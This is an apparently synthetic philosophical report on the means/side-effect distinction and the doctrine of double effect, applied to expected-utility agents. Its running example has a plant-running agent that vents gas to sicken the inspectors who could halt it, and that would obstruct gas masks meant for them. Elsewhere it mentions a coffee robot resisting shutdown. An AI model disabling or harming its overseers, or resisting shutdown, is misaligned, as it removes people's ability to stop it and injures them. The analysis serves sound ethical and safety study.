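# Means and side effects in agents that maximize expected utility

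## The question, the terms and one worked example

When people judge an action, they often distinguish harm that somebody used to achieve a goal from harm that was only a by-product. A burglar who knocks out a guard to reach a safe harms the guard as a means. Somebody who drives to work along a busy road knows that the exhaust slightly harms the people who live beside it, but this harm is a side effect because it does nothing to get the driver to work. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries about how much this difference matters, and criminal courts draw their own lines between a result that the accused wanted and one that the accused only foresaw.

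The difference is easy to see in burglars and drivers but harder to find in an agent that maximizes expected utility, the standard model of a rational chooser in economics and decision theory. Such an agent gives each available plan a single number, measuring how good the plan's results are on average, and carries out the plan with the highest number. If only the total outcome counts in the ranking, what could make one harm something the agent seeks and another incidental?

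### Expected utility and outcome-ranking agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a long walk and an umbrella. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home. Rain has a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. Each combination of act and weather leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly the walker prefers it: 5 for staying dry but having to carry the thing, 0 for getting wet, 10 for staying dry with free hands. The expected utility of an act A is the probability of each outcome o, given A, times the utility of o, summed over all the outcomes:

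EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would score higher than taking it, 4.4 against 4.

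Utility in this sense need not be pleasure or selfish gain. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a utility function, and so does a parent who would die to save a child. The theory constrains how an agent trades off the things it values, but not what those things are.

Here, a *plan* is an act in this sense, a whole course of action with all its steps. An *outcome* is how things turn out, described in whatever detail the agent's utility depends on. The agent values outcomes for their own sake and values plans for the outcomes they lead to. So the theory represents what the agent chooses and the result it values, but it does not separately represent the events in between, and a means is usually one of those events.

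Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define this kind of scoring formally for AI systems. Their reward function assigns a number to each outcome and to nothing else, so how an outcome came about doesn't affect its score. They call such objectives consequentialist and contrast them with objectives that evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when engineers train a system to imitate what people do. Even when two plans tie, the agent in their model looks first at the distribution of outcomes each plan leads to. They worry that a very capable agent will do enormous damage if it pursues an objective of this kind that only approximates what its designers wanted. This report draws on their definition and calls an agent *outcome-ranking* if it scores every available plan by its total expected outcome and chooses the plan with the highest score.

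### Ends, means and side effects

An *end* is something the agent values for its own sake. A *means* is something the agent brings about because it helps produce an end. A *side effect* is a consequence of the plan, foreseen or not, that is not among the agent's reasons for choosing the plan.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a paper about how to define intention for AI systems, gives two cases that show the difference between means and side effects. In the first, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Although Bob knew this would happen, the car's destruction is a side effect, because it did nothing to get him the money. In the second, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee has to get hold of beans, work the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. All of these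 are means, including the resistance, although nobody gave the robot the goal of resisting.

Bob may have been sorry about the car, and if he had liked Alice more he might have left the garage standing. An effect can weigh heavily against a plan and still be a side effect, but it can't be one if it counts in the plan's favour.

The everyday word "intentionally" blurs the distinction between means and side effects. In a well-known example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because that is what his employer pays him for. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. The poisoning is not a means to his wage, since he would earn the same for pumping clean water. Whether he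 did it intentionally is therefore a poor test of whether the harm was a means.

### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction became important in ethics through the *doctrine of double effect*, usually credited to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. He sets out the argument in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica* published online by CCEL, a library of Christian texts. One act can have two effects, of which the person intends only one, while the other is "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker saves his own life and kills the attacker. Since he intends to save his life, his act is lawful, provided that he uses no more force than he needs. He may not aim at the death itself. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers fighting the enemy, may do that, and only for the public good.

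Later Catholic writers turned this into a general rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* collects several versions. In one common version, a person may do something that has a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, he doesn't will the bad effect, the good effect does not come about through the bad one, and the good is large enough to make up for the bad. The traditional Catholic form absolutely forbids killing the innocent as a means. This report concerns the looser view that harm intended as a means or end is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.

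Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Suppose that the same number of civilians die in both raids and that both pilots are equally certain of the deaths beforehand. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber might not.

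A harm is not acceptable just because it is a side effect. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying he only meant to relieve the pain. Harm as a means is not always wrong either, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives.

### The plant example

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and its utility equals the plant's output. Each unit counts the same, so a one-half chance of losing 4 units is as bad for the agent as a certain loss of 2.

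The plant gives off a waste gas. If the agent filters the gas, which takes up some production capacity, the plant produces 100 units. If it vents the gas unfiltered, the plant produces 103. With probability one half, inspectors stationed at the plant halt production for a while, which reduces output by 4 units. The expected loss from inspections is therefore 2 units whether the agent filters or vents.

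The agent can vent the gas north or south. If it vents north, the gas will make the people in a village ill. The villagers have no influence on the plant, because they don't work there and nobody acts on their complaints. If it vents south, the gas will reach the inspectors' post, and the inspectors will fall ill and leave, so nobody will halt production.

| Plan | Output without a halt | Expected loss from a halt | Expected utility | Who falls ill |
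|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100 | 2 | 98 | nobody |
| Vent north | 103 | 2 | 101 | the villagers |
| Vent south | 103 | 0 | 103 | the inspectors |

The agent vents south.

If the agent had vented north, most people would have called the villagers' illness a side effect. The northern plan beats filtering by 3 units, all from leaving the filter off, and it would have been worth the same 101 if the villagers had been away that week. The inspectors' illness looks like a means. The southern plan beats filtering by 5 units, of which 3 come from leaving the filter off and 2 come from the inspectors' absence, which their illness causes.

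The last column of the table is there for the reader and plays no part in the agent's utility. The agent compares only the three totals, 98, 101 and 103, and chooses the option with the largest. A different plant could have the same totals. Suppose the southern duct is more efficient, so that output there is 105, and the gas drifts over a farm while the inspectors stay healthy. The expected loss is again 2 and the total is again 103, and the farmer's illness is as clearly a side effect as the villagers' was. Both plants give the same ranking, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

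If the difference is anywhere in the agent, it has to be in whatever produced the numbers. To arrive at 103 in the original plant, the agent must have used a model in which venting south lowers the chance of a halt from one half to zero. That model might or might not include the illness as a step by which venting prevents the halt. An agent that had simply learned from old records that halts never follow southern venting would reach the same total without representing anybody's health. It isn't obvious whether the illness is then still a means *for the agent* or only a means to someone who knows why the inspectors left.

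It doesn't help to make the agent care about illness. Take 1 unit off for every group of people who fall ill, and the totals become 98, 100 and 102. The agent still vents south. The deduction is the same for the villagers and the inspectors, because illness is illness however it came about. A believer in double effect would want the inspectors' illness to cost more than the villagers' on account of the part it plays in the plan, and a score that depends only on output and the number of people ill has no way to do that. (Such a believer would not let the agent vent north either. Three units of output is a poor reason to make a village ill when a filter is available.)

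### Whether the line exists and whether it matters

This example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether anything about how the agent works, or what it would do, makes the inspectors' illness a means and the villagers' illness a side effect. The second is whether that difference makes venting south morally worse.

These questions can have different answers. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, a set of lectures from 1980, accepted that the two bombers have different intentions but denied that this made any moral difference. He identified the difference in intention by asking whether each pilot would have called off the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which other beliefs change along with that one. If none do, both pilots fly, since the terror bomber still believes that the raid will break morale.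 If the pilot also changes every belief he would infer from it, both stay at home. The tactical bomber is sure that he can't destroy the factory without killing the people around it, so he would infer from the absence of deaths that the factory was still standing. The pilots act differently only if the change extends to beliefs about the results of the deaths but not to beliefs about their causes. Then the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber flies.

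The same exercise works for the plant. If we remove the villagers' illness and everything that would have resulted from it, venting north is still worth 101. If we remove the inspectors' illness in the same way, they stay at their post, so the value of venting south falls from 103 to 101, the same as venting north. Venting south still beats filtering, so the agent would still vent, which will be a problem later in the report. This calculation requires knowing what causes what.

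Whether the line exists also matters in practice, even to someone who shares Bennett's doubts about its moral weight. Bennett considers a raid that a civilian survives. A terror bomber who sees this has a reason to drop another bomb, but a tactical bomber doesn't. This didn't change Bennett's mind, partly because the doctrine is supposed to hold even when every result is certain. But things do go wrong at chemical plants. If somebody gave the villagers gas masks, the northern plan would lose nothing, so the agent would have no reason to interfere. Masks for the inspectors would reduce the agent's output by 2 units, so it would give up anything less than that to keep the masks from arriving.

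Most of what follows is about whether the distinction between means and side effects exists in the agent, which isn't obvious even for humans. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, points out that people debating double effect assume a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect, weigh it while deciding, go ahead, and still not intend it. But it is plausible that a decision includes everything the person weighed in making it, and that people intend whatever they decide to do. If both are true, a fully rational person who weighs an effect and goes ahead must intend it.

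## Does choosing a whole outcome mean intending all of it?

If people intend every harm they weigh and go ahead with, whether it helps them or not, there is no distinction between means and side effects. The argument that they intend all these harms took its modern form in the 1980s, but two English utilitarians, who judged actions by the happiness they produce, had already defined "intention" differently.

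### Bentham and Sidgwick on foreseen consequences

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham classified consequences by their role in a person's decision. A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect was not one of those causes. A directly intentional consequence is *ultimately* intentional if the person would have acted for its sake alone, and *mediately* intentional if the person wanted it only for what it would bring about.

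Bentham's example is King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aims at a stag, sees the king riding the same way, and shoots anyway, thinking he is as likely to kill the king as the stag, the king's death is obliquely intentional. If he shoots the king because he hates him, the death is ultimately intentional. If he shoots the king only to rob his body, it is mediately intentional.

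In these terms the inspectors' illness at the chemical plant is mediately intentional and the villagers' illness would be obliquely intentional. Bentham's distinction depends on what produced the decision. But a chain of causes is easier to find in Tyrrel, who wants money, therefore wants the king dead, and therefore shoots, than in an agent that adds up a score for each plan and compares the totals. Every term in the sum helps cause the result, so if the agent subtracts 1 unit for each group of people who fall ill, the villagers' illness helps cause the final ranking even though it counts against the plan. A link in Bentham's chain therefore has to be something that counted in favour of the act. He evidently meant this, since he also calls the chain a chain of motives.

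Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought it best, for exact moral or legal discussion, to include under "intention" every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that nobody escapes responsibility for a bad consequence he foresaw by pleading that he didn't desire it, and that such consequences are "clearly chosen or willed by us" along with the ones we want. Sidgwick kept the word "motive" for the consequences people desire, or for the desire itself. So a man who lies under oath to save his father's life can have a good motive and a wrong intention.

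The first reason doesn't show much about intention, because people can be responsible for harms they didn't intend. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is responsible for the crash without having intended or even foreseen it. Even under Sidgwick's wider usage, a believer in double effect could still draw the old distinction by saying that harm is harder to justify when the person wanted it. The second reason is more threatening to the distinction. If choosing a plan means choosing everything one foresees in it, there may be no separate, narrower kind of intention.

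### The package deal argument

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) turned this thought into a puzzle about rational choice. Information Philosopher's web page *Double Effect* reprints his starting case, a version of the two bombers. Terror Bomber targets a school, while Strategic Bomber targets a munitions plant next door to a school. Strategic Bomber has worried a lot about the children his bombs will kill and has concluded that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs their deaths.

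The worry is what gets the argument going. If the children had never crossed Strategic Bomber's mind, nobody would be tempted to say that he had chosen their deaths. The argument runs:

1. A rational chooser who seriously considers an effect of an option weighs the option and the effect together, as one package.
2. He decides on what he weighed, so his decision covers the whole package.
3. He intends whatever he decides on.

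Strategic Bomber therefore intends the children's deaths, just as Terror Bomber does.

Bratman defended the first premise by describing a mistake he called "Divide and Ignore", in which somebody notes the drawbacks of an option one by one, sets each aside, and never adds them up. At the plant, venting north gains 3 units over filtering. Suppose it also had four drawbacks worth 1 unit each. An agent that compared the gain with one drawback at a time would find the gain larger every time, so it would vent and end up 1 unit worse off than if it had filtered.

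Bratman defended the second premise by appealing to honesty. Someone who has taken an effect seriously is deciding about the action together with the effect, so a clear-headed decision should cover both. The third premise is close to common sense. Andrew Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, compares intention with belief, since thinking about what is true ends in a belief and thinking about what to do ends in an intention. A request to decide to do something without intending to do it is hard to make sense of.

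### Options in decision theory

Strategic Bomber has some grounds for denying that he intends the whole outcome he chooses. He began by thinking about a munitions plant and noticed the school afterwards. Bratman described options as starting out small, often as a short chain of means to an end, and growing as the person notices further effects. The order in which a person thinks of the parts of a package is therefore some evidence of which part the plan is for.

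An outcome-ranking agent need not have had any such thoughts, which makes it the strongest case for the argument. In *Objects of Choice* (2020), Wolfgang Schwarz describes two main accounts of what a rational agent in decision theory chooses between. In the statistician Leonard Savage's account, an option is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Venting north assigns "99 units, villagers ill" to the state in which the inspectors will halt production and "103 units, villagers ill" to the state in which they won't. Venting south assigns "103 units, inspectors ill" to both. The two illnesses appear in these lists in the same way, and neither is marked as the reason for choosing the option.

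The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treats an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "the gas goes south". Schwarz explains why such a proposition has to leave out some details. Suppose somebody is about to eat a wild berry without knowing whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If the option were "eat a blueberry", the calculation would ignore the risk of poisoning. The option should therefore be only "eat a berry from that bush".

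Replacing complete bundles with Jeffrey's thinner options doesn't make one illness intended and the other a side effect. When options are complete bundles, the package deal argument implies that the agent intends whichever illness its plan causes, the inspectors' or the villagers'. With thin options, the agent chooses only that the gas goes south or that it goes north, and merely predicts what follows. Neither option includes an illness, so the agent intends neither illness.

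*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020), which deals with the principle that people should take the means to their ends, contrasts taking a means for the sake of an end with picking a more or less self-contained option, which somebody might have picked for quite different reasons. The agent's list of options doesn't include those reasons, so "Vent south" is the same entry whether an agent picks it to get rid of the inspectors or to save the cost of filtering.

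The argument still needs its third premise, that the agent intends what it chooses. Decision theory can't establish this because it has probabilities, utilities and options but no separate state called intention. The premise has to come from a theory of intention, and the main replies to Bratman's puzzle each offer a different one.

### Keeping side effects out of the decision

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject the second premise. As Rozeboom reports their views, Harman thinks that a decision should stay as close as possible to the simplest case, in which a person chooses an end and a plain set of means. People can keep track of side effects in their beliefs, so including them in the decision too would waste mental effort. Goetz argues that the content of a decision depends on the reasons that explain it, so it includes only the features of an action that the person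 counts in its favour.

Rozeboom replies with the case of a father who can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview, but he can't face deciding to leave the child at school, so he treats that as something he merely predicts. He knows everything he needs to know, but he hasn't settled what to do. Rozeboom also points out that discovering a serious cost after making a decision can reopen deliberation. If believing that one will bear a cost were enough to accept it, the discovery wouldn't have this effect. So a decision that ends deliberation has to include the costs.

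This is persuasive about fathers but hard to apply to the plant. The agent has no uncomfortable thought to avoid, and once it has compared 98, 101 and 103 it has nothing left to decide. Harman's reason doesn't apply either, because an ideal outcome-ranking agent has already worked out the whole outcome of every plan, so it has no mental effort to save.

Goetz's rule does better. The inspectors' illness adds 2 units to the southern plan, so the decision includes it. The villagers' illness adds nothing to the northern plan, so a decision to vent north would leave it out. Both results match common sense. But the rule also includes side effects that the agent merely welcomes. Rozeboom imagines a woman who wants to ask for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She notices that her request will distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she would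 like that too. The distraction counts in favour of asking, so Goetz's rule includes it in her decision, although she isn't asking in order to distract anybody. A person can distinguish her purpose from the effects she is merely glad about, but an outcome-ranking agent adds the value of both to the same total.

### Intending less than one decides

Bratman keeps the second premise and gives up the third. People plan how to achieve what they intend, and they try again if they fail. Strategic Bomber decides on the whole package, but he doesn't plan how to kill the children or try again if they survive. Bratman uses personal policies to explain how the deaths drop out of the intention. Strategic Bomber may have a policy against killing children, which keeps their deaths out of his intention because intending them would conflict with it.

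Rozeboom and Peet find this explanation weak. On Bratman's account, a bomber with no such policy would have no reason not to intend the whole package, yet his relation to the deaths seems no different. Peet adds that policies have exceptions. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt can leave it off in special circumstances and still have the policy, so the raid might be an exception. And if the policy does apply, a bomber who knowingly breaks it doesn't become consistent by not intending the breach.

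The plant agent is like the bomber, except that it has no policy. Its utility function is the only thing it has that could keep side effects out of its intentions. If only a policy could do that, the agent would intend the villagers' illness when it vented north.

Rozeboom tries to explain where the narrower intention comes from. He argues that people have to assign an end to an option before they can weigh it. The mother considers asking for the day off *in order to* watch the parade, so while she deliberates, she has a conditional intention to ask for that purpose if she decides to ask. Once she decides, the condition is met and she simply intends to ask in order to watch the parade. Her decision also covers the drawbacks, for the reason the father's case illustrates, but her intention stays narrow. Including the side effects in it would be wasteful, because people have to keep track of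 the means to whatever they intend.

This explains why decision and intention overlap without being the same. Peet objects that it requires denying that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning, and he doubts that accepting a side effect takes less mental effort than intending it. Outcome-ranking agents raise a further difficulty. Rozeboom insists that assigning an end takes more than believing that the action will promote it and wanting it to. The mother believes that her request will distract her supervisor and wants this to happen, but the distraction isn't what she would be asking for. An outcome-ranking agent has only beliefs and wants, in the form of probabilities and utilities. If Rozeboom is right about people, his account gives no reason to think that such an agent has intentions narrower than its choices, or any intentions at all.

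Neil Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, keeps the link between deciding and intending but denies that deciding on a whole outcome entails intending each part of it. The bomber intends the combination of destroying the depot and killing the children, but it doesn't follow that he intends each one on its own. He has the joint intention only because he thinks the two are inseparable, and he would drop it if he could separate them. He *aims at* the part whose prospect he takes to be the reason for going ahead with the whole, and he *accepts* the rest.

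Roughley finds the same pattern in a case that involves hope rather than action. Polly follows an election in a distant country and hopes a certain party will win because its economic policy could end the country's poverty. She also expects the party to govern repressively, but nobody would say that she hopes for the repression.

On this view, what an agent intends depends on its reasons, which suits an agent that ranks outcomes better than accounts based on policies or conditional intentions do. The agent doesn't take anything to be a reason in the way Polly does, but its model might show how much each part of a plan adds to the score. In the southern plan, the inspectors' illness adds 2 units and leaving the filter off adds 3. Either gain would have been enough to beat filtering, but only the illness puts the southern plan ahead of the northern one. Which gain counts as the reason for venting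 south therefore seems to depend on what the agent would otherwise have done.

### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet makes this dependence part of what intention is. He starts from a variant of the case of the man who pumps poison into a house. A billionaire offers Ben 3 million dollars to fill a house with poisonous gas. After starting, Ben discovers a family inside. He doesn't want to kill them, but he won't be paid if he stops, so he keeps pumping. It sounds false that Ben intends to kill the family, but not that he intends to kill them *rather than stop pumping*. It is false that he intends to kill them rather than let them live, since he would gladly keep pumping in an empty house.

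On Peet's view, intention relates an agent, an action and an alternative, much as preference does when someone prefers coffee to tea. Having an *all-out* intention to do something means ranking it above every alternative. Ben ranks the killing above only one alternative, so his intention is *merely contrastive*. Peet can then keep all the premises of the package deal argument. Ben decides to kill the family only in a qualified way, accepting their deaths so that he can keep pumping, and so he intends the killing in the same qualified way.

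The view solves other problems too. Suppose Michael plays two video games at once, each with a target, and knows that he can't hit both targets. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally, but he can't rationally intend to hit both. On Peet's account, he intends to hit the first rather than neither and the second rather than neither, and these intentions don't conflict.

At the plant, the agent's choices can be compared in pairs:

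| Plan chosen | Alternative | Lead in units | Lead if the illness had no further effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent south | Vent north | 2 | 0 |
| Vent south | Filter | 5 | 3 |
| Vent north (southern duct closed) | Filter | 3 | 3 |

The inspectors' illness accounts for the whole of the first lead and part of the second. The villagers' illness contributes nothing to the third.

In all three rows, Peet's wording is that the agent intends to make certain people ill *rather than* take the alternative. Like the statement that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, this is true of any foreseen harm in a plan that beat another plan, so it doesn't distinguish the villagers from the inspectors. To distinguish them, we have to compare each plan with one in which the agent vents and nobody falls ill. The northern plan would be no worse if the villagers stayed healthy, so the agent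 doesn't intend to make them ill rather than leave them well. The southern plan would be worse by 2 units if the inspectors stayed healthy, so the agent does intend to make them ill rather than leave them well.

These alternatives aren't on the agent's list of plans, and the choice of which to add affects what the agent counts as intending. Peet suggests that people under pressure may divide the possibilities crudely, into those where they do a thing and those where they don't. With the southern duct closed, this division gives "villagers ill" 101 and "villagers well" 98, so the villagers' illness counts as something the agent intends outright. A very fine division has the opposite problem. If the inspectors might go on holiday at no cost to the plant, the agent would be just as happy with that, so it no longer ranks making them ill above every alternative. Peet allows that an all-out intention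 may need to rank above only the relevant alternatives. For the plant, the relevant alternative is the same plan with the harm and its results removed, but the ranking itself doesn't determine this.

The word "intends" also probably adds nothing here. Peet admits that merely contrastive intentions don't do everything that philosophers expect of intentions. He argues that their function is to help people carry out plans they find hard to stomach. Ben has to steel himself, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. The plant agent has no scruples to overcome. Saying that it "intends" one thing rather than another means only that the first scored higher and the agent chose it. Peet's account does specify which scores to compare, and an agent can supply them only if its model can score a plan with one of its effects removed.

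### Certainty doesn't make a harm useful

Whether an agent seeks a harm depends on how the harm contributes to its goal, not on how probable the harm is. The argument for counting every foreseen harm as intended draws much of its appeal from cases where the harm is certain, since it may seem perverse to call the villagers' illness a mere by-product when the agent knows they will fall ill.

Let *p* be the probability that the villagers fall ill if the agent vents north. The plan is worth 101 whether they fall ill or not, so its expected utility is

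*p* × 101 + (1 − *p*) × 101 = 101

for every value of *p*. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 1, the agent gains no reason to vent north that it didn't have before. Now let *q* be the probability that venting south makes the inspectors ill. The southern plan is worth 103 if they fall ill and 101 if they don't, so its expected utility is 101 + 2*q*. Even if *q* is only 0.05, the southern plan is worth 101.1 and beats the northern one. The agent vents south for the sake of a one-in-twenty chance of making the inspectors ill, and their illness is no less a means for being unlikely.

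If the agent also loses 1 unit when the villagers fall ill, the northern plan is worth 101 − *p*, so it is least attractive when the illness is certain. At *p* = 1 the agent still vents if the southern duct is closed, because 100 is more than 98, but it does so despite the illness. A rule that treats harms as intended whenever they are certain would imply that the agent sought the illness in the case where it reduced the plan's value most.

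These sums hold everything fixed except the illness and its results. If the gas reached the village only when the plant ran at full power, news that the villagers were ill would be good news about output, but making them ill some other way would not increase output. Schwarz describes a similar difference between two forms of decision theory. *Evidential* decision theory scores an option by how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it, while *causal* decision theory scores it by what would happen if the agent took it. To find out whether a harm is a means, one has to ask what the harm would cause, as causal decision theory does for options.

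Acceptance doesn't require certainty either. In Peet's version of the case, Ben expects the family to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping if they don't. His attitude to the deaths is much the same, although he no longer believes they will happen. Certainty may still affect how much a person is to blame, and criminal law treats virtual certainty as a special case. But if a harm is of no use to the agent, being certain of it doesn't make it a means.

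### A better model leaves few harms irrelevant

Foresight also includes knowing what a harm will lead to, and this makes it harder to separate means from side effects than certainty does. Roughley describes a pilot who bombs a munitions depot, knowing that children nearby will die. The enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths, although this wasn't the pilot's plan. Roughley thinks it would be absurd to condemn the raid for this reason, since the same raid would then have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. A harm is a means, in the sense that matters to double effect, only if the person thinks of it as one.

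An agent with a better model than the pilot's would have found the connection beforehand. The plant example made the villagers' illness irrelevant by stipulation: the villagers have no influence on the plant. With a more detailed model, the agent might discover that they do have some. Suppose that it finds these effects of their illness:

| Effect of the villagers' illness | Change in expected output |
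|---|---|
| Fewer cars on the road that the plant's lorries use | +0.03 |
| Less demand for water from the river that cools the plant | +0.02 |
| The shop where the workers buy lunch closes | −0.01 |
| The clinic is full, so injured workers wait longer | −0.02 |
| One chance in 1,000 that officials act on a complaint, costing 50 units | −0.05 |

The total is −0.03, so venting north is now worth 100.97. If the agent learns that officials never act on complaints, the last row disappears, the total becomes +0.02, and the plan is worth 101.02. The total is exactly zero only if the illness has no effect on the plant or all its effects happen to cancel. Each possibility becomes less likely as a model includes more connections, so a sufficiently well-informed agent will find that almost every harm affects its goal at least slightly.

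When the total is +0.02, the illness counts slightly in the plan's favour, so by the strict definition it is no longer a side effect. A person might reply that he welcomed the clear road but didn't vent the gas to get it. Sidgwick doubted that people can always choose their motives in this way. If someone believes an action will promote two ends and desires both, he can't aim at one and refuse to act from his desire for the other. Sidgwick discusses a prosecutor who brings a justified case against a man he hates. The prosecutor can't keep the malice out of his decision to prosecute, but he can refuse to do the extra things that only malice would prompt, such as insulting the accused.

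The plant agent has no way to refuse the 0.02, so it adds it to the 3 units it gains by not filtering. If two northern ducts were otherwise equally good, it would use the one that made more villagers ill. Such small benefits can therefore determine which plan the agent chooses when many are nearly tied. But the 0.02 hardly explains why the agent vents at all, since it would do so for the 3 units alone. One could call a harm a side effect if it contributes less than some share of a plan's lead over the alternatives, but the agent's calculation provides no basis for choosing the cut-off.

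Which effects an agent takes into account depends on its model and its goal. Rozeboom agrees with Bratman that a rational person needn't think of every effect that might matter, and an agent with a coarse model will also miss most small effects. An agent that cares only about this week's output can ignore everything that happens to the plant afterwards.

Better models reveal drawbacks for the plant as well as benefits. Three of the five effects in the table are negative, and sick neighbours can harm a plant much more than that, since they may sue or block the gates. Where the total is negative, the agent accepts the harm but doesn't seek it, which matches the common-sense view of the villagers' case. At −0.03, the agent would give the villagers gas masks if the whole supply took less than 0.03 units of output, but at +0.02, it would give up anything less than 0.02 units to keep the masks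 from them.

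## Harms that also remove an obstacle

A detailed model could find a benefit of 0.02 units in the villagers' illness only by tracing it through traffic and river water. The inspectors' illness is worth 2 units simply because healthy inspectors can halt production and sick ones can't. Anyone who oversees an agent can stop its plan, so a harm that disables them raises the plan's score by the loss they were expected to cause. This gain grows with the chance that they would stop the plan. If the inspectors were certain to halt production, instead of doing so half the time, the expected loss and the value of their illness would both rise from 2 units to 4.

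The agent may have another good reason for the same plan, and then it is hard to tell what it was aiming at. Suppose the wind always blows south, so the gas reaches the inspectors' post whichever duct the agent uses, and the agent can only vent or filter. Venting is worth 103, but would be worth 101 if the illness kept nobody away from work. Filtering is worth 98. The agent gains from making the inspectors ill, but it would have vented without that gain.

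### The removal test

One way to tell whether an agent sought a harm is to ask whether it would still have chosen the plan if the harm had brought it no benefit. Bennett's exercise with the two bombers is a version of this *removal test*. The plant agent would still vent with the wind fixed, so it didn't need the illness.

The answer changes if the agent can also send the gas north. The gas still makes the inspectors ill for the same 2 units, but those 2 units alone now determine where the agent sends it.

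A better filter has a similar effect. If the wind is fixed southward and engineers improve the filter until filtering is worth 102, the agent still vents, for 103. But it would filter without the benefit of the inspectors' absence, so it now needs the illness. A worse filter makes the agent look more innocent. If filtering were worth only 53, venting would lead by 50 units, and 49 of them could come from the inspectors' absence without changing the agent's choice. The result of the test depends on the agent's other options as much as on the harm.

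Philosophers also disagree about which question to ask. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, collects three versions of the test, which are whether the plan would have failed without the effect, whether the agent would have done something else to bring the effect about, and whether the agent would have been disappointed without it. At the plant, with the wind fixed, these give different results. The plan wouldn't fail if the inspectors stayed well, but the agent would still give up some output to keep gas masks from them. It has no feelings to disappoint, though its score would be lower if they stayed well. Markoč treats each version as a necessary condition for intending an effect. By that standard the agent doesn't intend the illness, because the plan would have gone ahead without it.

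### Acting because a harm will happen

The philosopher Frances Kamm rejects the removal test because she thinks a person can need an effect without intending it. Liao (2008) describes Kamm's example in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. A host wants to give a party in order to have fun. The party will leave a mess that he isn't willing to clean up alone, but he knows that his guests will feel indebted to him and help. Without their indebtedness he would cancel. He gives the party *because* they will feel indebted, but he doesn't seem to give it *in order to* make them feel that way.

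Kamm explains this by ranking the host's reasons. Fun is the primary reason for the party. The mess could outweigh it, but the guests' help removes that obstacle. The help is therefore only a secondary reason, and the host doesn't intend it. Double effect distinguishes intending an effect from merely foreseeing it. Kamm adds a third relation, acting because of an effect, and calls the result the *doctrine of triple effect*.

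Harm to an overseer can fit the same pattern. Suppose the wind is fixed southward and the inspectors now halt production only if they detect unfiltered gas. If the agent vents and the inspectors stay well, a halt still has a probability of one half and would reduce the total by 10 units. Filtering is worth 100, since it provokes no halts. If the inspectors stayed well, venting would be worth 103 − 5 = 98, and the agent would filter. But the gas makes them ill, which prevents halts, so venting is worth 103 and the agent vents. The 3 units saved on the filter correspond to the fun, the halts to the mess, and the illness to the guests' indebtedness.

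Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, explains that the host doesn't aim at his guests' help because nobody does something in order to reduce the bad consequences of doing it. By the same reasoning, the agent doesn't vent in order to prevent halts that only venting would provoke. Kamm's distinction would then class the inspectors' illness as unintended in exactly the case where healthy inspectors would have deterred the agent from venting.

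Kamm developed the distinction to deal with a trolley case. In the basic version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it, but may not push somebody in front of it to stop it. Double effect explains both judgments, since the one death is a side effect of turning the trolley, but pushing uses the victim as a means. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would continue around the loop and kill them if the person on the side track weren't there to stop it. Turning the trolley now saves the five only because it hits that person, but Thomson thought it was still permissible, because a little extra track could hardly make such a difference. If she is right, double effect gives the wrong result in the loop case.

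Kamm argues that the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him. She says the bystander first aims to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a new problem, since the trolley would come back and hit them from behind, but the collision prevents this. Liao replies that nobody aims only to save people from being hit from the front. The bystander wants to save the five, and turning the trolley would not save them without the collision. The host, by contrast, has a real aim that the mess would spoil.

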